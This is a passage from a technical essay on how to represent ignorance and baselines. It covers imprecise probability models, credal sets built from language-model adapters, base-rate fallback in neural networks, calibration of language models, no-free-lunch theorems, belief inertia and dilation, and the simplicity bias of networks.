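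The earlier table of 1,000 cells shows how much can depend on s. All three observations fell in the same two cells, so Walley's model gives those cells a combined probability of at least 75% with s = 1 and at least 60% with s = 2. Jeffreys's prior gave them 0.8%, far below both ranges. The credal set would include Jeffreys's prior only if s were at least 500, and the range would then run from 0.6% to 100%. Choosing a small s therefore amounts to assuming that options already seen will probably turn up again.

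Coolen and Augustin (2005) collect several objections of this kind in *Learning from multinomial data*. After a single draw, the lower probability that the next marble has the same colour is 1/(1 + s), or 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. This is surprisingly high when the bag might contain a thousand colours. After n draws, the upper probability of a colour not seen before is s/(n + s), however many colours have appeared. With s = 2, it is 25% after six draws, whether all six marbles were blue or all were different colours. Most people would think a new colour much more likely in the second case.

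Coolen and Augustin's own model has no s. They imagine the colours as segments of a wheel, one segment for each colour, with unknown sizes and in an unknown order. The n draws so far are n lines on the wheel that divide it into n slices, and the next draw is equally likely to fall in any slice. A slice between two lines of the same colour must belong to that colour. A slice between lines of different colours could belong to either, or to a colour that nobody has seen yet. When at least two colours have appeared, a colour seen n_i times therefore has the range

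$$\frac{n_i - 1}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{n_i + 1}{n}$$

For Walley's six draws, the probability of red is between 0 and 2/6, and the probability of blue is between 2/6 and 4/6. The upper probability of an unseen colour is 1/6 if all six marbles had the same colour and 1 if they were all different.

This model avoids the choice of s, but its results depend on the categories chosen for recording the data. Suppose four draws produce one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble. The probability that the next is red or yellow then ranges from 0 to 1. Recording red and yellow as a single colour narrows the range to between 1/4 and 3/4. Coolen and Augustin accept this, arguing that a more detailed record leaves less information about each category.

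### Credal sets for language models

Walley's model requires counts of similar observations, which a language model usually lacks for a new question. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead build a credal set from several versions of the same language model.

They started from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each, they trained five *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in size, the parts of the model they modify, how fast they learn and which random resample of the training data they use. The training data doesn't show which of these settings is right, so each adapter produces one plausible set of probabilities for the answers.

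Designers usually average such probabilities, which brings back the problem of the two coins. Suppose there are four options. Four adapters could each give 97% to a different option and 1% to each of the others, or all four could give every option 25%. The average is 25% per option in both cases. Manchingal and colleagues keep the smallest and largest probability for each option, so the range is 1–97% in the first case and exactly 25% in the second. (Formally, their credal set also includes every weighted average of the adapters' distributions, but this doesn't change the smallest and largest values.)

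The system then decides by *interval dominance*. It gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no other answer beats in this way. For example, if the range is 58–75% for Paris and 15–32% for Lyon, with less for everything else, the system answers "Paris". If one more adapter gives Paris 35% and Lyon 50%, the ranges widen to 35–75% and 15–50%, and the system returns both cities.

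The rule has no threshold to tune, but it doesn't always distinguish disagreement between adapters from uncertainty they share, although the ranges do. It returns all four options both when four adapters each favour a different option and when all four give every option 25%. Someone who wants to know why the system hasn't chosen a single option has to look at the ranges.

On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the systems committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions, depending on the model and the set, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the fact that supported the answer, the systems committed about twenty percentage points less often, on 65–71% of questions. The answers they still committed to remained accurate, so the models could apparently answer many of these questions without that fact.

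The effect was much larger on CoQA, a set of open-ended questions about passages of text. The systems committed to an answer on 31–48% of the questions when given the right passage and on 4–8% when given the wrong one.

Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options, so the method constructs one. It writes out the completions that the adapters make likely and uses each adapter to judge which of them mean the same. Two completions count as one answer only if they are judged equivalent under every adapter. For each adapter, the method then adds up the probabilities of the completions that share a meaning. Some probability always remains on completions it didn't write out. Their meanings are unknown, so the method adds this remainder to the upper probability of every meaning. A wrong passage spreads the adapters' probability over many unlikely completions, which increases the remainder. The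 probability ranges then overlap, and the system doesn't commit to an answer.

As with the price of a pen, answers need to be grouped by meaning. On one set of trivia questions with passages, one adapter began its answers in lower case and the others used capitals, so a system that compared only the first tokens almost never committed to an answer, even when the adapters agreed.

Much of the improvement over a single model comes from having five adapters, whether or not they are treated as a credal set. For each method, Manchingal and colleagues dropped the fifth of CoQA questions with the highest uncertainty. On the rest, the original Gemma model got 79.5% right, the average of the five adapters 84.5%, and the credal version 85.0%. With Gemma, the credal version had a clearer advantage in detecting replaced passages. When one intact and one replaced passage were drawn at random from the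 trivia questions, its lower probability ranked them correctly 88% of the time, compared with 72% for the best score based on averaging. For Qwen, a score based on averaging did better.

The width of the ranges depends on which adapters the designer trains and how many. An additional adapter can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but can never narrow the range, so training more of them makes the system more cautious. In the experiments, this effect levelled off at about four adapters. Manchingal and colleagues think the ranges from five adapters are still somewhat too narrow. When they grouped answers by confidence into 30 bins, the range contained the actual accuracy in 24 of them. Most of the failures were in the most confident bins.

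Adding more adapters of the same kind can't correct a mistake they all inherit from the original model. If that model has learned a common misconception, all five adapters may give it a high probability, and the range will be narrow. Training can also produce agreement that has little to do with evidence. On harmful requests, the Gemma system committed 97% of the time, always to a refusal, compared with 38% on ordinary instructions. A narrow range here means only that the designer's changes to the fine-tuning made little difference to the answer, unlike in Walley's model, where it means that someone has drawn many marbles.

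## The base rate as the baseline

The accounts so far concern what a system should believe before it has any evidence. A trained classifier is rarely in that position. Even when it has no useful evidence about a particular case, it has been trained on thousands of labelled examples, which show how often each answer occurs. Some machine-learning researchers therefore think that a system with no other evidence should report the base rate.

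Suppose a condition affects 1% of patients, and a classifier has to give a probability for a patient whose scan came out blank. A report of 50% has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.693, whether or not the patient is ill. A report of 1% has an expected log loss of

$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056$$

which is about a twelfth as much. The 1% report does far worse for the one patient in a hundred who is ill, with a loss of 4.6, but such patients are too rare to offset the gain on everyone else. No other fixed report does better, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

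Base rates also avoid the paradoxes of redescription. If records show that a third of travellers come from France, this remains true whether or not the list separates Ireland from Great Britain. But Haldane's prior gives the same estimate as the observed frequency, so both have the fault of assigning zero probability to any answer that hasn't occurred yet. Using a base rate also requires records. The account therefore covers what to report when one case is uninformative, but not what to believe in complete ignorance.

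It also doesn't solve the problem of the two coins. A doctor might report a 1% chance of disease after studying a clear scan or after getting a blank one, and the resulting 99% on "healthy" looks confident either way.

### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks often fall back on something like the base rate without being designed to. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call this fallback the *optimal constant solution*, the single answer that gives the lowest average training loss when a network has to ignore its input. Under log loss, this is the base rate of each class, as it was for the blank scan. For a network that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average of the training values.

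They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions, and tested them on less familiar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects that had appeared in training only as photographs, and product reviews by new users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The better it did this, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the best constant answer.

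Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a set of weights and usually adds constants that are the same for every input. Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal tends to weaken from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would produce if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant answer.

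For the rare condition, the constant might be log-odds of −4.6, or a probability of 1%. A familiar scan with clear signs of illness might add 6, which raises the probability to 80%. If an unfamiliar scan adds only 0.5, the probability is 1.6%.

The reason the constants should match the base rates is less obvious. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks learn the best constant answer before they learn to distinguish one input from another. They proved this for a simplified class of networks with constant terms, which learn the feature shared by all the examples fastest. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, did the same even without constant terms, because the training images resembled one another. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the resemblance between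 classes.

The constants may match the base rates early in training but not at the end. Kang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-class network, the final constant depends only on the training examples that are hardest to classify. It matches the best constant answer if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### When networks don't fall back

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages moved towards the constant when photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

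*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains a theorem that seems to contradict this pattern. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, the network's scores change at a constant rate with distance. If one of two classes leads by 0.5 at some distance, it leads by about 5 at ten times that distance. Its probability rises from 62% to 99.3%, and approaches 100% as the distance keeps growing.

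The two results are compatible. Pixel values have a limited range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that each result is right in its own setting. It adds that falling back on a constant may be more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling answer raises less suspicion than an extreme one.

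Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network's class probabilities approach equality as an input moves far from all the training examples. Each class's score depends on how close the input is to those examples, so at a great distance every score approaches zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal probabilities. The network in the theorem has no constant terms. If constants were added, the probabilities would instead approach whatever baseline the constants encode.

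### Telling the base rate from equal probabilities

When every class is equally common, the base rate is the uniform distribution. CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, has the same number of pictures in each, so a network that falls back on the base rate gives every class 10%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it would do the same if its scores shrank to zero.

Results from some of their other networks can separate the two explanations. Networks that predicted a number along with its variance gave larger variances for unfamiliar inputs, whereas shrinking outputs would have produced smaller ones. Another network predicted the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As pictures of cars became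 noisier, the predictions approached these values, and a system that chose the action with the highest predicted reward abstained more often.

Rubruck and colleagues trained people and networks to match items with sets of labels, some of which were more common than others. (For the people, the items were planets and the labels were plants.) Early in training, both chose the most common labels too often, including for items that didn't have them. Treating every label as equally likely wouldn't explain this preference for common labels.

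The clearest test on a language model is in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. A training question counted as unfamiliar if the original model gave the right answer a low probability. For the first model, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

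So the second model fell back on the answer rates among the training questions it had been unable to answer, not on equal probabilities or the overall base rate. If half of its training questions had been unfamiliar, for example, the overall rates would have been 12.5% for A and D and 37.5% for B and C. A similar experiment with trivia questions also suggests that the fallback comes from the unfamiliar training questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to those questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to training questions at random, the model's use of the phrase didn't vary with familiarity.

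### Should the fallback be uniform?

Designers have often chosen equal probabilities deliberately. In *Outlier Exposure*, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, a classifier trains on its usual data and also on unrelated inputs, with a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution on the unrelated ones. For K classes with probabilities p_k, the penalty is

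$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

This is the average log loss the network would have if each unrelated input were given a label chosen uniformly at random. In effect, the method adds a second population to the training data, in which every class has the same base rate.

Training a classifier to give every class equal probability on foreign inputs works well for detecting them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier set to catch 95% of foreign inputs, the share of ordinary pictures that caused false alarms fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. A classifier of house numbers could detect emojis, although its extra training pictures were natural images. The equal probabilities serve only as an alarm signal, though. They aren't a correct belief about an emoji, because an emoji is none of the ten digits and any division of the probability among them is wrong.

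When some classes are much more common than others, the signal becomes less reliable. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* finds that detectors mistake foreign inputs for members of common classes, and members of rare classes for foreign inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested using the class frequencies as the target in such cases, but found that uniform targets worked well enough on their datasets.

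*Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the class frequencies are in principle the correct baseline. If an input is statistically independent of the known classes, Bayes' theorem leaves the probabilities of those classes where they were before the input arrived. Those probabilities are equal only if the classes were equally common. Jiang, Liu and colleagues then trained a classifier on photographs with very uneven class frequencies and tested several detectors of unfamiliar inputs. GradNorm, which compares the classifier's output with the uniform distribution, correctly ranked 71% of random pairs of one unfamiliar and one ordinary picture, and 76% when the class frequencies replaced the uniform distribution. A simpler detector based on the highest class probability improved only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

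The frequencies may be hard to find, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023) describes earlier work in which uneven targets did better than uniform ones, but says that an accurate prior for foreign inputs is hard to obtain. It instead trains the classifier with an extra class for those inputs. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) also uses an extra class, and calls the uniform distribution "an ineffective prior" when classes are uneven. Uniform targets remain a standard option, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests both approaches, among other methods, on images of plant disease.

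### Correcting a model with an empty input

A language model can favour one answer before it reads the case at hand. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and then asked it to classify the text "N/A". They thought it should assign 50% probability to each label, but it assigned 61.8% to "positive".

Their method, *contextual calibration*, divides each answer's probability by the same answer's probability for "N/A". This brings "N/A" to 50% positive. A real review that started at 60% positive would drop to about 48% and be classified as negative instead. In practice, they averaged over three supposedly empty inputs. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

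The preferences this correction removes are partly base rates from the wrong population. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or common in its original training text. On a set of articles with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When the topics are equally common, correcting towards equal probabilities also corrects towards the true base rate, so the improvement doesn't show which is the better target.

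It is also hard to find an input that contains no information. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" pushes a model towards the positive answer in sentiment tasks. The researchers used random words instead, but the result depended on where the words came from. When a model had to decide whether tweets were hateful, it showed no preference when given random English words. Given random words from the tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 95%, although the two classes were almost equally common.

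*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse failure. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to say yes, perhaps because the two texts match. Contextual calibration then corrects for a preference that real inputs don't produce. With PaLM 2-S, one of Google's models, this correction reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%.

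The paper's alternative, *batch calibration*, estimates the preference from the model's average output over a batch of real inputs. It scored 82.5% on the same task. Over 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

Averaging over real inputs creates a different problem, because the average includes the true base rate as well as the model's bias. Suppose a model estimates perfectly that 1% of patients are ill on average, and that one particular patient has a 5% chance. Dividing by the averages gives

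$$\frac{0.05/0.01}{0.05/0.01 + 0.95/0.99} \approx 84\%$$

The correction has replaced an accurate base rate with an even one, so anyone whose chance of being ill is above 1% is now classified as ill. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that uses batch calibration, acknowledges that the method lowers accuracy when the true answers are very uneven. The system raises the averages to the power of 0.75 before dividing by them, which removes only part of the preference and would still leave the patient in the example at 62%.

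*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, for a two-way choice, all these methods compare the model's log-odds with a reference point and differ only in whether that point comes from an empty input, random words or a batch of real cases. The paper treats batch calibration as a way to locate a model's bias rather than as a deployable fix.

### What recent language models do without evidence

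Recent tests suggest that language models don't reliably fall back on any of these baselines. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models medical questions with too little information to answer, along with an option to say so. GPT-4o chose that option more often than the other models, but in only 38% of cases. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) gradually removed the supporting text for a question. The models' sampled answers became more varied, as they should, but their confidence didn't respond properly to the loss of information.

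*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about pairs of scientists to test one plausible fallback, guessing the name that occurs more often. A model that does this should favour the more famous scientist and make more errors when that scientist is the wrong answer, but the model made fewer. Even when its beliefs about each scientist separately didn't settle the question, it chose the more famous one less than half the time in several settings. Fame is only a rough substitute for frequency in the training data, but the result counts against a simple pull towards familiar names.

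Models can do better when a problem states the base rate. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models used base rates quite accurately in their own reasoning, then judged another person incompetent and immoral for making the same kind of inference. *CogBias* (2026) cites a less favourable result from 2024, in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Using a stated rate is also easier than knowing which rate applies when none is given.

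### Choosing the zero point

Measured skill depends on the reference, as with Brier's rain forecasts, and it can vary greatly between references when one answer is rare. For the condition that 1% of patients have, a system that reports 1% for every patient has an average Brier score of about 0.02. Always reporting 50% scores 0.5, so the system has a skill of 96% against that reference. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where an even forecast gets 0, the system would average about 92 out of 100. Its skill against the base rate is zero, and its forecasts don't distinguish one patient from another.

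Using climatology as the reference still leaves a choice of base rate. Suppose it rains on 50% of winter days and 10% of summer days, and each season lasts half the year. A forecaster who knows only the season and forecasts its base rate has an average Brier score of 0.34.

| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Skill of the seasonal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 32% |
| Yearly rate, 30% | 0.42 | 19% |
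| Seasonal rate | 0.34 | 0% |

The chance level of a test can mislead in the same way. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, but if C is correct on 40% of them, always answering C gets 40%.

Some measures have the same chance level whatever the base rate. On the pair-ranking measure used for the detectors above, an uninformative detector gets 50% however rare foreign inputs are. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported a measure based on the share of alarms that are genuine, and its chance level equals the share of inputs that are foreign. Their tests had one foreign input for every five ordinary ones, so chance was about 17%. With equal numbers, chance would have been 50% and the same score much less impressive.

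### Which population, and has it changed?

The choice between yearly and seasonal rates is an example of the *reference-class problem*. Every case belongs to many populations with different base rates. The condition may affect 1% of all patients, 8% of those over 70 and 0.3% of those who exercise regularly. For a 75-year-old who runs every day, all three rates apply and none is clearly right. Narrower groups contain fewer people, so the natural advice to use the narrowest group that fits can leave too little data. If the records include only three runners over 70, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and so on the disputed choice of imaginary counts.

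Kang and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that it is better to take the base rate from the cases the system couldn't answer from what it knew than from the whole training set. For instance, rare diseases might be more common among scans that a classifier can't interpret than among scans in general. But this group is useful only if new unfamiliar cases resemble the old ones.

The study of the eight datasets assumed that the mix of correct answers stays roughly the same. That assumption is doubtful, because an unfamiliar input is itself a sign that the population may have changed. The study shows that networks tend to give a constant answer, which they do because it was useful on the training data. The training did not test whether the same constant suits a different population.

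Suppose the classifier moves from general screening to a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the condition. The expected log losses are:

| Report | 1% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.929 |
| 5% | 0.081 | 0.640 |

Reporting the old base rate now does worse than reporting 50%, as it would whenever more than about 15% of patients are ill. Equal probabilities therefore give some protection against an unknown shift, but they do much worse than the old base rate if no shift occurs. A report of 5% does only slightly worse than the old base rate in the original population and still does better than 50% in the clinic. Choosing it requires an opinion about how far the rate might have moved, which can't come from the old records.

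Missing information about a case can also be evidence. If 1% of patients are ill, and scans come out blank for 10% of ill patients, who find it harder to keep still, and 2% of healthy ones, a blank scan raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 4.8%. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) tested whether language models use such patterns in clinical data, and found that models without special adaptation did not.

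## Which baselines allow learning

A system that starts in ignorance should be able to learn from evidence, but some of the most neutral-looking baselines make this impossible.

### Sequences and proportions

Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row, and a system has to predict the tenth toss. The system's prediction depends on what it treated as equally probable before the first toss.

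A learning system may start by giving the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. After nine heads, only two of those sequences remain possible, one ending in heads and the other in tails. They are still equally probable, so the probability of heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2.

Now suppose that it gave the same probability, 1/11, to every possible number of heads from 0 to 10, and divided each share equally among the sequences with that number. Ten heads can happen in only one way, so that sequence gets the whole 1/11. Nine heads and one tail can happen in ten ways, so nine heads followed by a tail gets only 1/110. The probability of heads on the tenth toss is therefore

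$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 1/110} = \frac{10}{11}$$

or about 91%. A flat prior over the coin's chance of heads, α, leads to the same answer. It gives n heads in a row a probability of

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^n \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

and dividing the 1/11 for ten heads by the 1/10 for nine gives 10/11 again.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied both rules in the mid-twentieth century. In his terminology, a *state-description* specifies what happens in every individual case, while a *structure-description* specifies only how many cases there are of each kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares his measures to the beliefs of an agent that has not yet learned anything. Carnap rejected equal weights for state-descriptions because with them experience never affects a prediction, and at first he preferred equal weights for structure-descriptions. He later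 treated both as special cases of the formula with imaginary counts. An imaginary count of 1 per option gives the 10/11, and the prediction approaches 1/2 as the count grows without limit.

A system that gives every sequence of coin tosses the same probability makes a strong assumption about the proportion of heads. Over 1,000 tosses, it assigns about 99.9% probability to a proportion between 45% and 55%. A system that gives every number of heads the same probability assigns that range only about 10%, but it makes a strong assumption about sequences. Over ten tosses, it makes ten heads 252 times as probable as any particular sequence of five heads and five tails. Both systems give heads a 50% probability on the first toss.

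### No free lunch

A classifier faces a similar problem. A complete labelling of all its possible inputs is a sequence of labels, much like a sequence of heads and tails. *No-free-lunch theorems* describe what happens if every complete labelling is equally probable. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof of one. Whatever labels the system has seen, all K labels remain equally probable for an unseen input, so every algorithm has the same expected error rate on unseen inputs:

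$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, the error rate is 90%, the same as for random guessing. In one example, a system that has observed a blue sky every day for a thousand years would assign equal probabilities to a blue sky and a green sky tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter attribute the conclusion of these theorems to the assumption that all labellings are equally probable, and so do Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Both reject the common argument that the theorems rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program that is shorter than the string by 20 bits or more. A system that treats all labellings as equally probable therefore gives almost no probability to labels with a pattern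 worth finding. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of image collections and data tables, most took up far less space than random labels would.

Giving sequences of coin tosses unequal probabilities doesn't guarantee learning either. A system that is certain each toss has a 70% chance of heads, regardless of earlier tosses, gives the sequences unequal probabilities but never changes its prediction. To learn, its predictions for later tosses must depend on the results of earlier ones.

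### Belief inertia

Credal sets can fail for the opposite reason. The vacuous set includes every opinion about the coin, and some of these opinions never change.

Suppose the set contains every distribution over α, and the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. One distribution puts all its weight on α = 0.99. The results are extremely improbable if α is 0.99, but this distribution has no weight on any other value, so its probability of heads stays at 99%. Another distribution stays at 1%, and others stay arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The range of probabilities for heads on the next toss therefore still runs from 0 to 1, as it would after any other sequence of tosses. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

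The problem doesn't depend on members that put all their weight on one value. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, discusses a calculation of Rinard's with two hypotheses. The evidence is certain to appear if the first is true and has a 10% chance of appearing if the second is, so it multiplies every member's odds on the first by ten. If the initial probabilities of the first hypothesis run from 1% to 99%, three independent pieces of such evidence raise the bottom of the range to 91%. If they run from 0 to 1, even with both endpoints excluded, the bottom stays at 0, because however much evidence arrives, some member started low enough that its probability is still close to 0.

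Rinard concludes that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Elkin keeps the set but changes how the system updates. When evidence makes some members implausible, the system replaces them with plausible ones. For example, someone who learns that the coin is fair replaces the whole range with 50%. Elkin admits to not knowing a precise rule for choosing the replacements. A thousand tosses don't pick out a single probability as clearly as being told that the coin is fair.

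The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related idea, discarding members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Suppose the system discards any member that gave the observed tosses less than 1% of the probability that the best member gave them. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range narrows to about 65–74%. A 10% threshold would narrow it to about 67–73%. This allows learning, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and ignorance about the coin gives no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

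### How near-ignorance avoids inertia

Walley's near-ignorance model also starts with a range of 0 to 1, but all its members share the same total imaginary count, s, so every one of them can learn. If a member gives heads a probability of t before the first toss, then after one head its probability is

$$\frac{1 + st}{1 + s} = t + \frac{1-t}{1+s}$$

One head therefore moves every member 1/(1 + s) of the way towards certainty, or a third of the way if s is 2. With the same s, a member that starts at 99% drops to 66% after a single tail.

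The table shows how much depends on s:

| s | Range for heads after one head | Range after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99–100% | 70.0% (to one decimal place) |
| 2 | 33–100% | 69.9–70.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1–100% | 35–85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001–100% | 0.07–99.97% |

A system with a very small s jumps to conclusions, and one with a very large s hardly learns at all.

Fixing s also gives the system opinions before it has any evidence. With s = 2, every member gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two tosses landing the same way, although the set leaves completely open which way they land. The model can learn because every member has this much similarity between tosses built in.

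### When observations are fallible

So far, the system has seen exactly how each toss landed. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove that near-ignorance can prevent learning altogether when the system sees only an imperfect sign of each outcome. This happens if the observed data have a probability above zero for every possible value of the unknown chances, and that probability changes continuously with the chances. The credal set then remains vacuous about every quantity it was vacuous about before the data.

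Their main example is a medical test. Suppose the test gives the wrong result for 1% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. A system uses Walley's model with s = 2, sees one positive result, and wants the probability that the next patient is ill. A member that started with a probability t of illness now gives the tested patient a probability of illness of

$$w = \frac{0.99\,t}{0.99\,t + 0.01\,(1-t)}$$

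and gives the next patient a probability of (2t + w)/3.

If the test were perfect, w would be 1 for every member, and the range for the next patient would be 1/3 to 1. With the 1% error rate, a positive result is almost certainly a false alarm under a member that started at t = 0.0001, so w is about 1% and the next patient's chance of being ill is 0.3%. Members that started lower give chances even closer to 0, so the range is still 0 to 1. More positive results don't narrow it, because some member always started low enough that all of them are almost certainly false alarms.

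With a single prior, the test's error rate hardly changes the prediction. If t is 1/2, the next patient's probability of illness is 66.7% with the perfect test and 66.3% with the fallible one.

Piatti and colleagues also work out exactly when Walley's model can learn. The lower probability of illness rises above 0 only if the data include a result that no healthy patient could have produced, and the upper probability falls below 1 only if they include one that no ill patient could have produced. So if a test never gives false positives but sometimes misses the disease, a positive result can raise the lower probability, but no number of negative results can reduce the upper one.

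Piatti and colleagues argue that observation is almost always fallible, since people can misidentify even what they look at directly. The people who label training data make mistakes too. The paper recommends looking for starting points that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. In the example, leaving out members that start below 1% or above 99% gives a range of about 17–99% after one positive result. But the paper also cites a proof by Walley that only a range of 0 to 1 treats all the options alike and stays the same however they are listed. Any narrower range is therefore open to the paradoxes of redescription again. Near-ignorance seemed to offer both learning and protection from those paradoxes, but it can't when observations are fallible.

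### Evidence that widens the range

Dilation is the widening of a range by new evidence. Roger White's example of it uses a fair coin and a claim, X, that you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

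Before the toss, every member of your credal set gives heads 50%. The true label is on the heads side, so once you see "X" come up, you know the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false. Each member now gives heads the same probability it gave X, so a member that gave X 90% gives heads 90%. Since your range for X was 0 to 100%, your range for heads is now 0 to 100%. It would have widened the same way if "not X" had come up.

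White considers this a defect of credal sets. You knew beforehand that your range would become 0 to 1 whatever you saw, so White argues that you should have started with that range.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Joyce replies by considering each member separately. Seeing "X" is irrelevant only for a member that gives X exactly 50%. For the others, it is evidence about the coin, favouring heads for some and tails for others. The two possible results also lead to different states of belief, even though the range for heads is the same after either one. The member that gave X 90% moves to 90% for heads on seeing "X" and to 10% on seeing "not X". These average to 50%, so its initial probability for heads was reasonable.

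The reply explains why the range widens. Dilation is also less damaging to learning than belief inertia, because if the system later learns that X is true, every member becomes certain of heads. Still, the example is another reason not to use the width of a range to measure how little evidence a system has. The range was narrow before the toss because the coin was fair, and it widened when the system learned something.

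### The starting preferences of neural networks

Before training, a neural network is more likely to compute some functions than others. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that such a network might compute. The researchers drew a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. The simplest functions came up repeatedly, whereas if every function were equally probable, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

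With ordinary initial weights, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. But each extra bit also roughly doubles the number of functions, so the networks spread their probability almost evenly over levels of complexity. This is similar to the coin rule that gives every number of heads the same probability. In both cases, the probabilities are roughly even over these groups but extremely uneven over the individual functions or sequences of flips.

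Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training labels perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts, but the networks did well when the target function was simple. Networks with larger initial weights had a weaker preference for simple functions and made more errors on simple targets. All the learners did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also increased errors on photographs and handwritten digits, which suggests that the preference matters for realistic data too.

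Language models have a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues found that even randomly initialised ones favour simple continuations of a sequence of numbers.

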